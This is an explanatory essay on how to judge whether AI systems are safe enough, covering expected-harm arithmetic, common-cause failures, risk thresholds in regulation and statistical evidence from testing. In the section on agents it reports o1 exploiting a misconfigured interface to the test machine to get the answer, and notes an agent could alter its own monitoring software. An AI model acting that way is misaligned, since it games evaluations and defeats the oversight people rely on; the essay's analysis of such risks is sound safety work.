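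Varshney divided applications into two types. Type A applications, such as medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, affect people's lives and often involve few predictions and unrepresentative data. Type B applications, such as choosing which news story to show first, involve huge amounts of data and do little harm when they go wrong, so he thought developers could safely concentrate on average performance. This division fits current systems poorly, because a chatbot can give medical advice at the scale of a news site, which combines the stakes of Type A with the volume of Type B. His view that average performance is not enough when the stakes are high has held up better. Nine years later, the National Academies found that learned components fall short of safety-critical standards partly because they rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events.

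### From error rates to expected harm

To get from a model's error rate to the harm it causes, we need to know four things about each situation it will meet. Expected harm is then a sum over all the situations:

$$H = \sum_s f_s \times e_s \times u_s \times v_s$$

For each situation *s*, *f* is how often it occurs, *e* is the probability that the model makes a dangerous error in it, *u* is the probability that nothing catches the error, and *v* is the average severity of the resulting harm. This is the engineering definition of risk, with the probability of harm split into parts that different people can influence. The developer mostly controls *e*, while the warehouse owner has more control over the other three.

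Suppose a company has 200 forklifts, each with a camera and a model that detects people and applies the brake. Each forklift has to stop for someone in its path 50 times a day, which makes 10,000 encounters a day across the fleet. If the model misses 1 person in 10,000, it will fail to brake for someone about once a day. Few companies would accept a forklift running into someone every day, even if the model is 99.99% accurate. The law has its own tests for whether such a brake counts as a safety component.

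A driver or a second sensor can keep most misses from ending that way. If this backup catches 99% of the misses, one gets through about every 100 days. The backup adds as much safety here as a hundredfold improvement in the model would.

Suppose these figures came from well-lit aisles, but 5% of encounters happen in dim ones, where the model misses 1 person in 500. The 500 encounters in dim aisles produce one miss a day, and the other 9,500 produce 0.95. Total misses roughly double, although overall accuracy falls only from 99.99% to about 99.98%.

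| Aisles | Encounters a day | Misses a day | Uncaught misses a day if the backup catches 99% everywhere | Uncaught misses a day if it catches only 90% in dim aisles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well lit | 9,500 | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |
| Dim | 500 | 1.00 | 0.0100 | 0.1000 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.95 | 0.0195 (one in 51 days) | 0.1095 (one in 9 days) |

The last column matters most. The driver is the model's backup but may fail in the same conditions, because people also see worse in the dark. If the driver catches only 90% of the model's misses in the dark, an uncaught miss happens about every nine days instead of every hundred.

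The numbers are invented, but the effect of poor light is real. *Learning-Based Vision Systems for Semi-Autonomous Forklift Operation in Industrial Warehouse Environments* (2025) reports that shadows, glare, poor lighting and obstructed views make a forklift camera less accurate at detecting pallets. The evidence from cars is better. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, found in *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) that cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but that there was no difference at night on roads without streetlights. A buyer who knew only the average would wrongly expect the braking system to reduce crashes on those roads too.

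### When the backup fails too

In safety engineering, a common-cause failure is a single problem that disables several protections at once, such as a flood that stops two pumps in the same basement. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) warn in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that two "different" AI models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. Adding a second camera and a second model to the forklift could therefore add much less protection than one would expect from their separate test results.

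A fatal crash in Florida in May 2016 shows how a person and a machine can fail together. A Tesla in "Autopilot" mode didn't brake for a lorry crossing the road, and its driver, Joshua Brown, died. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the lorry's white side against a bright sky. Dobbe (2022) notes in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that US accident investigators also found that the automation's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and so rely on it too much. The same could happen in the warehouse. A driver whose truck brakes correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000 has little reason to stay alert, so improving the model might make the driver a less reliable backup.

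A backup that works differently from the main system is more likely to fail at different times. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on an autonomous forklift for construction sites, describes an obstacle check that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The check looks for any solid object and doesn't have to recognise a person. If it predicts a collision, the truck stops until an operator tells it to continue. Lidar supplies its own light, so a dim aisle shouldn't affect it much.

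Two protections can even have opposite weaknesses. Reflective clothing makes pedestrians easier for drivers to see but may make them harder for automatic braking systems to recognise, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) reports the underlying tests, in which three 2023 car models approached a mannequin at 40 km/h with different clothing and street lighting. If the forklift's camera had the same weakness, an alert driver would be good at spotting the people in safety vests whom it missed. So *u* has to be the backup's failure rate in cases where the model has failed, and the backup's average failure rate can be far higher or lower than that.

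Some safety researchers distrust this kind of calculation. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object in *Unsafe at any AUC* that organisations often multiply the failure probabilities of separate parts, get a tiny number and then ignore the risk. They say that taking such figures on trust, especially from the manufacturer, gives a false sense of control. Dobbe adds that a single average hides dangerous scenarios that nobody has spelled out. In the forklift example, a manager who hadn't thought of the dim aisles would have calculated 100 days and felt safe.

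This is a strong objection to trusting the total, but the total is still useful for comparing remedies. In the worst case in the table, halving the model's error rate in well-lit aisles would prevent only about 4% of uncaught misses. Without any change to the model, putting proper lights in the dim aisles would prevent about 91% of them, if the model and the backup then worked as well there as elsewhere. A separate walkway for pedestrians, which also requires no change to the model, would do even more, because it would remove most of the encounters. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on safety in complex systems, argues that eliminating hazards generally works better than adding redundant protections.

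The company could also install the same model at its entrance to count visitors. It would still miss one person in 10,000, but the only result would be a slightly low total, so *v* is practically zero and the hazard is gone. The model's best detection threshold would also change. *LiDAL* (2019), a paper on detecting people indoors with light, calculates how strong a signal should be before the system reports a person. A miss and a false alarm are equally bad for counting, but a miss might be 10 or 100 times worse for safety, so a safety system should respond to much weaker signals and accept more false alarms. The hazard would return if firefighters used the visitor count to decide whether the building was empty.

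### Does safety belong to the model or to the system?

Many safety engineers conclude from cases like this that a model by itself is neither safe nor unsafe. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor whose work on accidents has influenced much of this debate, uses the example of a gun in *Safety-III* (2026). The gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded mall, but it is safe to fire only in the desert.

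In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, since nobody can state safety requirements for a model without knowing where people will use it. Kroll and colleagues consider model testing necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. In their view, accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification.

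Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument to deliberate misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link, can look just like an ordinary work email. The harm is in the linked web page, which may never be part of the model's input, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They make exceptions for some outputs, including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also want to keep adversarial testing, mainly as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

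The opposing view is that some dangers can be assessed in the model itself. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen (2024) argues that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Frontier developers already test models for dangerous capabilities before anyone knows all the ways people will use them. McDermid and colleagues call this "upstream" safety, in contrast to the "downstream" safety of a product in its setting.

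In a comment on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, an Alignment Forum post, a reader compares a model to a metal rod that meets a safety standard for cars. The car would be just as safe if the standard had never existed, although using the rod would then be unwise. The comparison holds in that a model's abilities, like a rod's strength, don't depend on whether anyone has written a standard. But strength alone doesn't make a rod safe, because one that is strong enough for a small car may snap in a truck.

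Engineers outside AI also assess some parts without knowing where they will be used. The car safety standard ISO 26262 allows this, but McDermid and colleagues have found it difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that carmakers could fit to each wheel or to an axle, and analysing all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose model has vastly more possible arrangements than a motor.

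Model tests are better at ruling out a few specific dangers than at showing that a capable model is safe. If a model can't give useful help with a pathogen to anyone, with any tools, then *e* in the formula is zero for that harm in every situation, so the finding applies beyond the test. When a capable model behaves well in a test, the result is harder to apply elsewhere, because it may depend on the prompts, tools and safeguards used. A dangerous ability also doesn't show that harm is likely, since *f* and *u* may be small.

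A model's capabilities matter most when a developer publishes its weights, because the developer then can't ensure that anything will catch an error. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a developer who keeps the weights private can at least monitor requests and look for signs of misuse afterwards, which is easier than judging each request as it arrives. A developer can't do this once the weights are public. Users can also retrain the model, so it may not keep refusing harmful requests. That mainly leaves the developer to assess, before publication, what the model can do or could do after modest further training.

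### How agents strain the system view

An agent is an AI system in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, to reach a goal. The forklift's detector has no influence over which aisles the truck enters, so its owner can list in advance the situations it will face. But an agent's choices affect which situations it faces next.

In 2024, OpenAI tested its model o1 on a hacking exercise in which the target computer had failed to start because of a bug. The model searched the network and found a badly configured interface to the machine running the test. It used this interface to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the answer. McDermid and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of o1 as a case in which evaluation revealed "reward hacking", which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. No list of situations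 for that exercise would have included the model taking control of the machine running the test, and it did so partly because of how it responds to obstacles.

Agents also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about missing context. An agent asked to run an entire phishing campaign might write the email, build the fake login page and collect the passwords, so it has enough information to recognise the crime. An attacker could still divide the work among several agents so that none of them sees the whole plan. But the more of the work the attacker delegates, the more context the agent must have, and the more it matters whether the model refuses.

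The backup also becomes harder to analyse. A forklift's camera can't switch off its lidar, but an agent with enough access might change the settings of the software that monitors it. The probability of a dangerous action and the probability that nothing stops it would then both depend on the same model. This is a kind of common-cause failure, and a backup that works well against accidental errors may do little to prevent it.

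System safety methods could handle some of this. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply two of Leveson's methods to the possibility that people lose control of advanced AI. These methods treat an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when no part has broken. In Dobbe's version, a controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process it controls, a way to observe that process, and a model of how it works. For an agent, this means that its human supervisors must be able to see what it is doing, be able to stop it, and have a good idea of how it behaves.

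That last condition is why model tests matter even on the system view. Supervisors can't know how much access to give an agent, or how closely to watch it, unless someone has studied what the model can do and what it tends to do when something blocks its way. Kroll and colleagues go too far when they reject questions about risk "from AI" and look only at how components interact in specific systems, because with an agent, the model's tendencies are a large part of that interaction. But the system view is right that the same tendencies can be harmless or disastrous depending on the system. An agent that works around every obstacle can do little damage on an isolated computer with nothing valuable on it, but a great deal if it has the passwords to a hospital's network.

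The two sides also give different practical advice. Dobbe suggests that in many safety-critical settings the logical choice is to avoid general-purpose AI and build a simpler system that engineers can analyse. This is good advice for the forklift, because stopping for people doesn't require a general-purpose model. It is less helpful to a company that wants an agent because nobody can list the tasks in advance.

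## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?

A company can estimate how much harm its AI system is likely to cause and still not know whether the system is safe. If a fleet of forklifts will fail to stop for a person about once every hundred days, someone has to decide whether that is tolerable.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work in the UK, describes three basic ways to decide how much risk is acceptable. Regulators can set a maximum risk that no individual may face, whatever the benefits. They can compare the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents. Or they can require state-of-the-art protection everywhere. HSE sees problems with relying on any one of these. Maximum limits can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases, and comparing costs with benefits sets no upper limit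 on risk. Requiring state-of-the-art protection everywhere would make furniture factories install equipment designed to keep medicine factories clinically clean. Most practical tests therefore combine these approaches.

### As low as reasonably practicable

HSE's own test combines an upper limit on risk with a comparison of costs and benefits. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for almost any group of workers. For members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Below 1 in a million, HSE calls the risk "broadly acceptable" and doesn't usually require further action to reduce it. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if the organisation has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

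Under ALARP, an organisation must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE wrote *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* for inspectors of major chemical sites and has since withdrawn it. The guidance put the value of preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It also mentioned a suggestion that organisations facing the highest tolerable risks should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit.

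Suppose a warehouse has 500 workers and its automatic forklifts would kill one of them every 20 years on average. Each worker's risk is then 1 in 10,000 a year, which is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Better lighting would prevent 90% of these deaths, or 0.45 deaths over ten years, a benefit worth about £740,000. If the lights cost £1.5 million, about twice the benefit, an inspector could well tell the company to install them anyway. A £5 million walkway that prevented the remaining deaths over the same ten years would cost about 60 times its benefit, so the company could refuse to build it.

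ALARP suits AI in one way, because the standard rises as technology improves. If a cheap new sensor halves the number of pedestrians the system fails to detect, the company may have to fit it. But HSE expects organisations to start from established good practice, and there may be none for a new kind of AI system.

### A fixed numerical limit

Aviation has the best-known numerical target. In *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration tells manufacturers of large aircraft that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be. A failure that could kill a small number of people should have a probability of about 1 in 10 million or less per flight hour. For a catastrophic failure, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, the figure is 1 in a billion.

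British regulators derived this figure from their work on Concorde in the 1960s. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and the regulators guessed that 10% of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They wanted accidents from system faults to happen less than once in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the risk, which came to one in a billion flight hours. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed with it, and with other safety rules, have proved acceptably safe in service.

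| What the limit covers | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | HSE |
| Death of a member of the public from an imposed risk | 1 in 10,000 a year | HSE |
| An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year | HSE |
| Each possible catastrophic failure of a large aircraft's systems | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | FAA |

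A manufacturer can't satisfy the FAA with a low calculated probability of failure alone. Suppose a neural network finds the runway for an automatic landing and makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 landings. The manufacturer adds a second network with the same error rate and multiplies the two probabilities to get 1 in 10 billion. The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and with narrow exceptions it doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic. If both networks were trained on the same images, both might make a dangerous mistake in the same fog, and the design wouldn't meet the FAA's requirements however low the calculated probability was.

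### No worse than what it replaces

European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", which requires a new system to bring no more risk than the existing state of the art (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). If a hospital's nurses wrongly send home 12 seriously ill patients in every 100,000, a triage tool that wrongly sends home 10 would pass.

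This test is convenient because nobody has to set an absolute limit on risk. But it is only as demanding as its baseline. If exhausted nurses wrongly sent home 40 patients, a tool that wrongly sent home 35 would pass, even though hiring more nurses might do far more good.

Developers of frontier models often use a similar idea, "marginal risk", which is the risk a model adds to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies choose different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. They warn that risk could rise unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. If a developer treats increases of up to 5% over its last model as negligible, the risk could be 63% higher after ten releases. If companies use competitors' models as the baseline, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

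### Benefits that outweigh the risks

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices allows risks only if they are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. Regulators judge medicines in much the same way. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares AI with four older industries, reports that Denmark's medicines agency weighs benefits against side effects and can change its assessment as new data arrive.

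Suppose that, for every 10,000 patients, a skin-cancer tool finds 20 melanomas that doctors would have missed, misses 4 that they would have found, and sends 300 healthy people for unnecessary biopsies. A regulator could reasonably approve the tool, although few people would accept a car brake with that error rate.

The test works well here because each patient who takes the risk may also benefit. It works less well for the forklifts, since the warehouse owner gets most of the benefit and the workers take most of the risk. The benefits might outweigh the risks only because the savings are large. In such cases, a limit on each person's risk gives people protection that comparing totals does not.

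### What AI rules say about the level

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must then be "judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, and this wording doesn't specify who judges it. In practice, that judgment falls first to the provider, which has to run the risk management process.

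European standards bodies are drafting a standard for providers, prEN 18228 *AI Risk Management*. The May 2026 draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify any levels, so one forklift maker could choose a limit of 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in a million. The draft defines acceptable risk by "the current values of society", as Guide 51 does, so a provider has to work out what those values are. It recommends consultation to take different views into account.

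The draft also counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, even when the person suffers no material loss. An annex discusses how to set criteria for such harm. It is hard to say what rate of secret surveillance would be acceptable, and a provider is unlikely to find a suitable rate in aviation. The standards bodies plan to publish the final standard in March 2027, so the text may still change.

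In the US, NIST also leaves the acceptable level of risk open. In *Framing Risk* (2023), part of its AI framework, NIST tells organisations to follow existing rules on risk tolerance and, where there are none, to "define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. It accepts that in some situations nobody may yet be able to do this well enough to use the framework.

The UK has gone further for self-driving vehicles. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads in Great Britain that are safer than they would be without such vehicles. The government consulted on draft principles in 2026. According to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*,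 it wants the detailed regulations by the second half of 2027.

### Which human?

Human drivers vary widely, so whether a driverless car counts as safe enough depends on which drivers it is compared with. Suppose all drivers together cause 10 serious crashes per 100 million miles, careful and competent ones cause 6, and the safest tenth cause 3. A driverless car that causes 8 would beat the average and could save lives, but it would fail the UK standard, which uses careful and competent drivers as the benchmark. A car that causes 5 would pass, although the safest drivers do better.

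The cars in the RAND study, which were 10% safer than the average driver, would also fail on these figures. Parliament has in effect accepted some delay in exchange for a stricter standard. The stricter standard is reasonable because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and the law doesn't accept their driving as safe. But crash records don't separate careful drivers from careless ones, so regulators will have to construct the benchmark. Before drafting the principles, the UK government asked in *Automated Vehicles* for evidence on how to describe the standard and measure performance against it.

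Making roads safer overall is a separate condition. If cheap driverless taxis drew passengers away from trains, deaths could rise even if every taxi drove better than a careful human.

### When the harm falls on different people

Suppose driverless cars cut a region's total road deaths from 100 to 70 a year but raise pedestrian deaths from 20 to 30. Pedestrians would face 50% more risk, even though they may never ride in the cars. HSE's stricter limit for the public reflects the view that imposing a risk on someone needs more justification than letting them choose it.

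PACTS (2024), a UK transport safety group, reported that the government planned an equality and fairness principle to prevent self-driving vehicles from adversely affecting vulnerable road users. A strict version would forbid any increase in risk to any group. That would protect pedestrians, but it would also block a car that saves 30 lives a year if it raised the risk to even one group. The effect would also depend heavily on how regulators define the groups, because if they divide people finely enough, they will almost always find one that is worse off, such as cyclists on unlit roads in the rain. A limit on how much the risk to any large group may rise seems more workable.

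### Errors that no human would make

A driverless car might never speed or fall asleep but occasionally do something bizarre, as when the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian it had already hit. Whether such a car is as safe as a careful human depends on how we compare them. If we compare crash rates, rare strange errors count the same as ordinary ones, and the car can make up for them by avoiding ordinary crashes. If we ask what a careful driver would have done in each situation, the car fails with a single strange error. The UK Act's phrase "a level of safety" fits the comparison of rates better, but a court or newspaper looking at one crash will naturally ask what a careful driver would have done.

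Strange errors are a concern for reasons other than how often they happen. Pedestrians know roughly what mistakes human drivers make and can guard against them, which is harder with unfamiliar mistakes. A software fault can also affect every car in a fleet on the same day, whereas one bad driver doesn't make the others worse.

HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people addresses a similar concern. HSE based it on the risk that ministers had accepted from industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. An accident that killed exactly 50 people once in 5,000 years would cause only 0.01 deaths a year on average. If 1,000 people lived near a plant and each faced the maximum individual risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the average would be ten times as high. In later guidance for chemical sites, though, HSE preferred to count expected deaths, because researchers had questioned giving large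 accidents extra weight.

For many AI systems there is no suitable human to compare with. NIST points out that AI systems do different tasks from people and do them differently. A driverless car can at least be compared with the driver it replaces, but no person answers medical questions from millions of strangers at once. A chatbot might make errors at the same rate as a doctor and still do far more harm by repeating one mistake.

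### Should developers set the level?

NIST leaves the level of acceptable risk to organisations mainly because tolerable risk depends on the application and changes over time. A single number could not cover a CV filter, a forklift and an insulin pump. Developers also know their systems better than regulators do, and can revise a limit in a week. By contrast, the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the standard on risk management will not be ready until at least 2027.

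Experience in older industries gives this view some support. HSE describes its limits as guidelines and says they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death for construction workers was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Day-to-day safety depends mostly on good practice and the duty to keep reducing risk.

The case for public limits begins with the developer's conflict of interest. A company that releases a system early gets revenue sooner, but other people suffer many of the resulting injuries. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. This makes sense for a bank deciding how much of its own money to risk, but a carmaker also puts other people at risk of being run over. Unlike customers, who can refuse to buy a dangerous car, pedestrians have no choice about the risk.

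Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies define acceptable risk in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and that companies have to show that they stay within it. They wrote that AI companies, by contrast, mainly governed themselves. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have since taken effect, so the contrast is now less sharp in Europe. But letting providers decide how much risk is acceptable is still unusual for a technology that can kill bystanders.

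Regulators could set different public limits for different products, such as forklifts and insulin pumps, and let developers choose how to meet them. This answers most of the objection about context. The objection about speed is harder to answer, although under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") a rule can stay the same while the protection it requires improves.

Governments also have to decide whose opinion counts. HSE published its limits after Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that it publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He said public opinion should underlie the evaluation. Public opinion may not follow the statistics. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres. The historical risk of death was low, but the public had wanted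 a very high standard of care for children.

For self-driving vehicles, the transport secretary must consult organisations that represent businesses, road users and road safety. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* notes that the minister chooses which ones. A risk limit set by government can therefore still reflect the views of the groups the minister listens to, but voters can remove a minister more easily than they can remove a company's safety team.

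### Numerical limits for frontier models

Developers of frontier models mostly use capability thresholds instead of limits on risk. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, for example, the developer adds stronger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that crossing such a threshold shows only that harm is possible, not how likely it is.

Several researchers have proposed limits on the risk itself. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that companies use such limits to help set their capability thresholds. Because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, they said companies should still rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions. They thought regulators should ultimately define the risk limits.

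HSE's guidance for chemical sites gives an idea of what a limit might look like. Under it, the tolerable frequency of an accident falls in proportion to the number of deaths. If an accident that kills 50 people is tolerable once in 5,000 years, one that kills a million is tolerable once in 100 million years. HSE meant this criterion only for major industrial sites, but it would be odd to accept a much higher risk of a catastrophe because software caused it.

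Nobody can tell whether a model meets such a limit. Ziosi and colleagues name loss of control as a risk that lacks historical data. Experts can guess its probability, but a guess of 1 in 100 million may be wrong by a factor of a million.

Aviation's target also began with rough assumptions, so a number can be useful even if it is imprecise. But aircraft engineers can measure how often parts fail, and the FAA intends its figures only for hazards that can be controlled statistically. The FAA also excludes sabotage from its analysis. A limit for frontier models would have to cover deliberate misuse, including by attackers who change their methods after a failed attempt.

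This is a strong reason not to make release depend on a calculated probability alone, but a much weaker reason to leave the decision to developers, who can't estimate the probability either. The EU's code of practice nevertheless lets companies define their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk. A public body could instead specify which capabilities require which safeguards, and how large a margin for error to leave, without claiming to know the odds of a catastrophe.

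## What evidence can show that a system is safe enough?

Once someone has set a limit on risk, the developer needs evidence that the system stays below it. The most direct method is to run the system many times and count the failures. Showing that a system meets a strict limit would take more trials than anyone can run before release, so developers have to combine testing with other evidence.

### How many clean trials are enough?

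Suppose the developer of a pavement delivery robot wants to show that it hits fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the people it meets. If the robot has the same probability *p* of hitting someone at every encounter, and the encounters are independent, its chance of getting through *n* encounters without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

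$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, which is about −3. When *p* is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The robot must complete about 30,000 encounters without hitting anyone to support a claimed risk of 1 in 10,000, and 30 million to support 1 in 10 million. For 99% confidence, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.6. If the robot hits one person during the test, the multiplier rises from 3 to about 4.7, so the developer needs about 47,000 encounters instead of 30,000. If the developer repairs the fault and restarts the test, the earlier encounters no longer count.

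The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If the robot meets the same fifty employees 600 times each, the 30,000 encounters are little evidence of how it behaves around strangers. The trials also have to resemble real use, so a clean record in a quiet business park doesn't show that the robot is safe at a school gate. The robot must also stay the same. After an update, the developer can keep counting the old encounters only with good reason to think that the new software is no worse. Finally, somebody has to notice every failure, which is easy with a collision but hard with a triage tool that sends home a patient who collapses a week later.

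Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied similar arithmetic to flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets it would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Even a thousand computers would need more than three centuries. They also rejected an apparent shortcut, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a vote among the outputs decides the result. The calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and showing that they do would take just as much testing.

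### Test miles and real miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to be driven to show that they were safe. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate was no higher. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show before release that the cars were safe enough.

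At the time, Google's 55 driverless cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
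|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The crash counts come from reports that US law requires, and they include crashes that somebody else caused. The human rates come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Both sets of figures exclude freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the human figures from the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate because roughly one in three injury crashes is never reported to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers.

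This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than the average driver on those streets. The comparison is with all drivers rather than the "careful and competent" ones in the UK's standard, but the margin is wide. If careful drivers had 40% fewer injury crashes than the average, their rate would still be more than three times Waymo's. The gap also remains when the human drivers have newer cars. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models.

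Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had about 93. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where humans would have had 169, a much smaller reduction. The results apply only to places like those where the cars have driven. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that these are urban roads that the company mapped in advance, and that none of the cities gets much snow. The company can't adjust the comparison for time of day because the human mileage figures are yearly averages.

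The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles of human driving would result in roughly three deaths. A fleet with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of their threshold, and a single death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it reports them only together with serious injuries.

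Waymo has simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about familiar dangers such as speeding, but a set of human crashes doesn't include any caused by errors that only a machine would make.

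The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo defends this as common practice in vehicle research, since splitting the data into smaller groups makes the results less certain. But the combined figures describe the fleet's history better than they describe the latest release, which might contain a new fault. Waymo has issued several safety recalls despite its good totals.

### When testing can't reach the target

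Waymo gathered most of its evidence by carrying passengers and driving among other road users. A developer who wants to know more before release can reduce the number of trials needed in several ways.

The simplest way to make tests representative is to limit the conditions in which the system operates. If a delivery robot has a light sensor that sends it home at dusk, and it keeps to pavements that its developer has surveyed, the developer can test it in a fair sample of the conditions it will meet.

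A developer can also add an independent monitor. Suppose the robot's camera model misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000, and a separate laser sensor that stops the robot fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those cases. Together they miss fewer than 1 in 10 million. The developer can support the two figures with 30,000 and 3,000 clean trials instead of 30 million, at slightly lower confidence in the combined result. But the laser's failure rate has to hold in the cases where the camera fails, which are too rare to collect in large numbers. The developer therefore needs an argument about the design, for example that darkness blinds the camera but not the laser. Butler and Finelli's objection to voting programs applies here too, and good engineering can weaken it but not remove it.

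The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes several such designs. A detector can check for unfamiliar inputs or suspicious outputs and hand control to a simpler backup. A supervisor can instead keep the model's choices within safe limits, for instance by capping the robot's speed based on its distance from the nearest object. If the limits are too tight, the robot follows the limiter and the model adds nothing. A moving robot also needs room to stop, so the detector has to act early enough for the robot to reach a safe state.

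Developers can also concentrate their tests on the hardest situations. Suppose the robot could hit people only when they step out from behind a parked van, which happens in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. To show an overall rate below 1 in 10 million, the developer would need 30,000 trials of that situation without a collision, and could run many of them in simulation. This number is enough only if collisions happen in no other situation and the simulator is realistic. The Bureau of Indian Standards text advises developers to check simulators against physical tests, which also reveal problems that simulators tend to miss, such as hardware delays.

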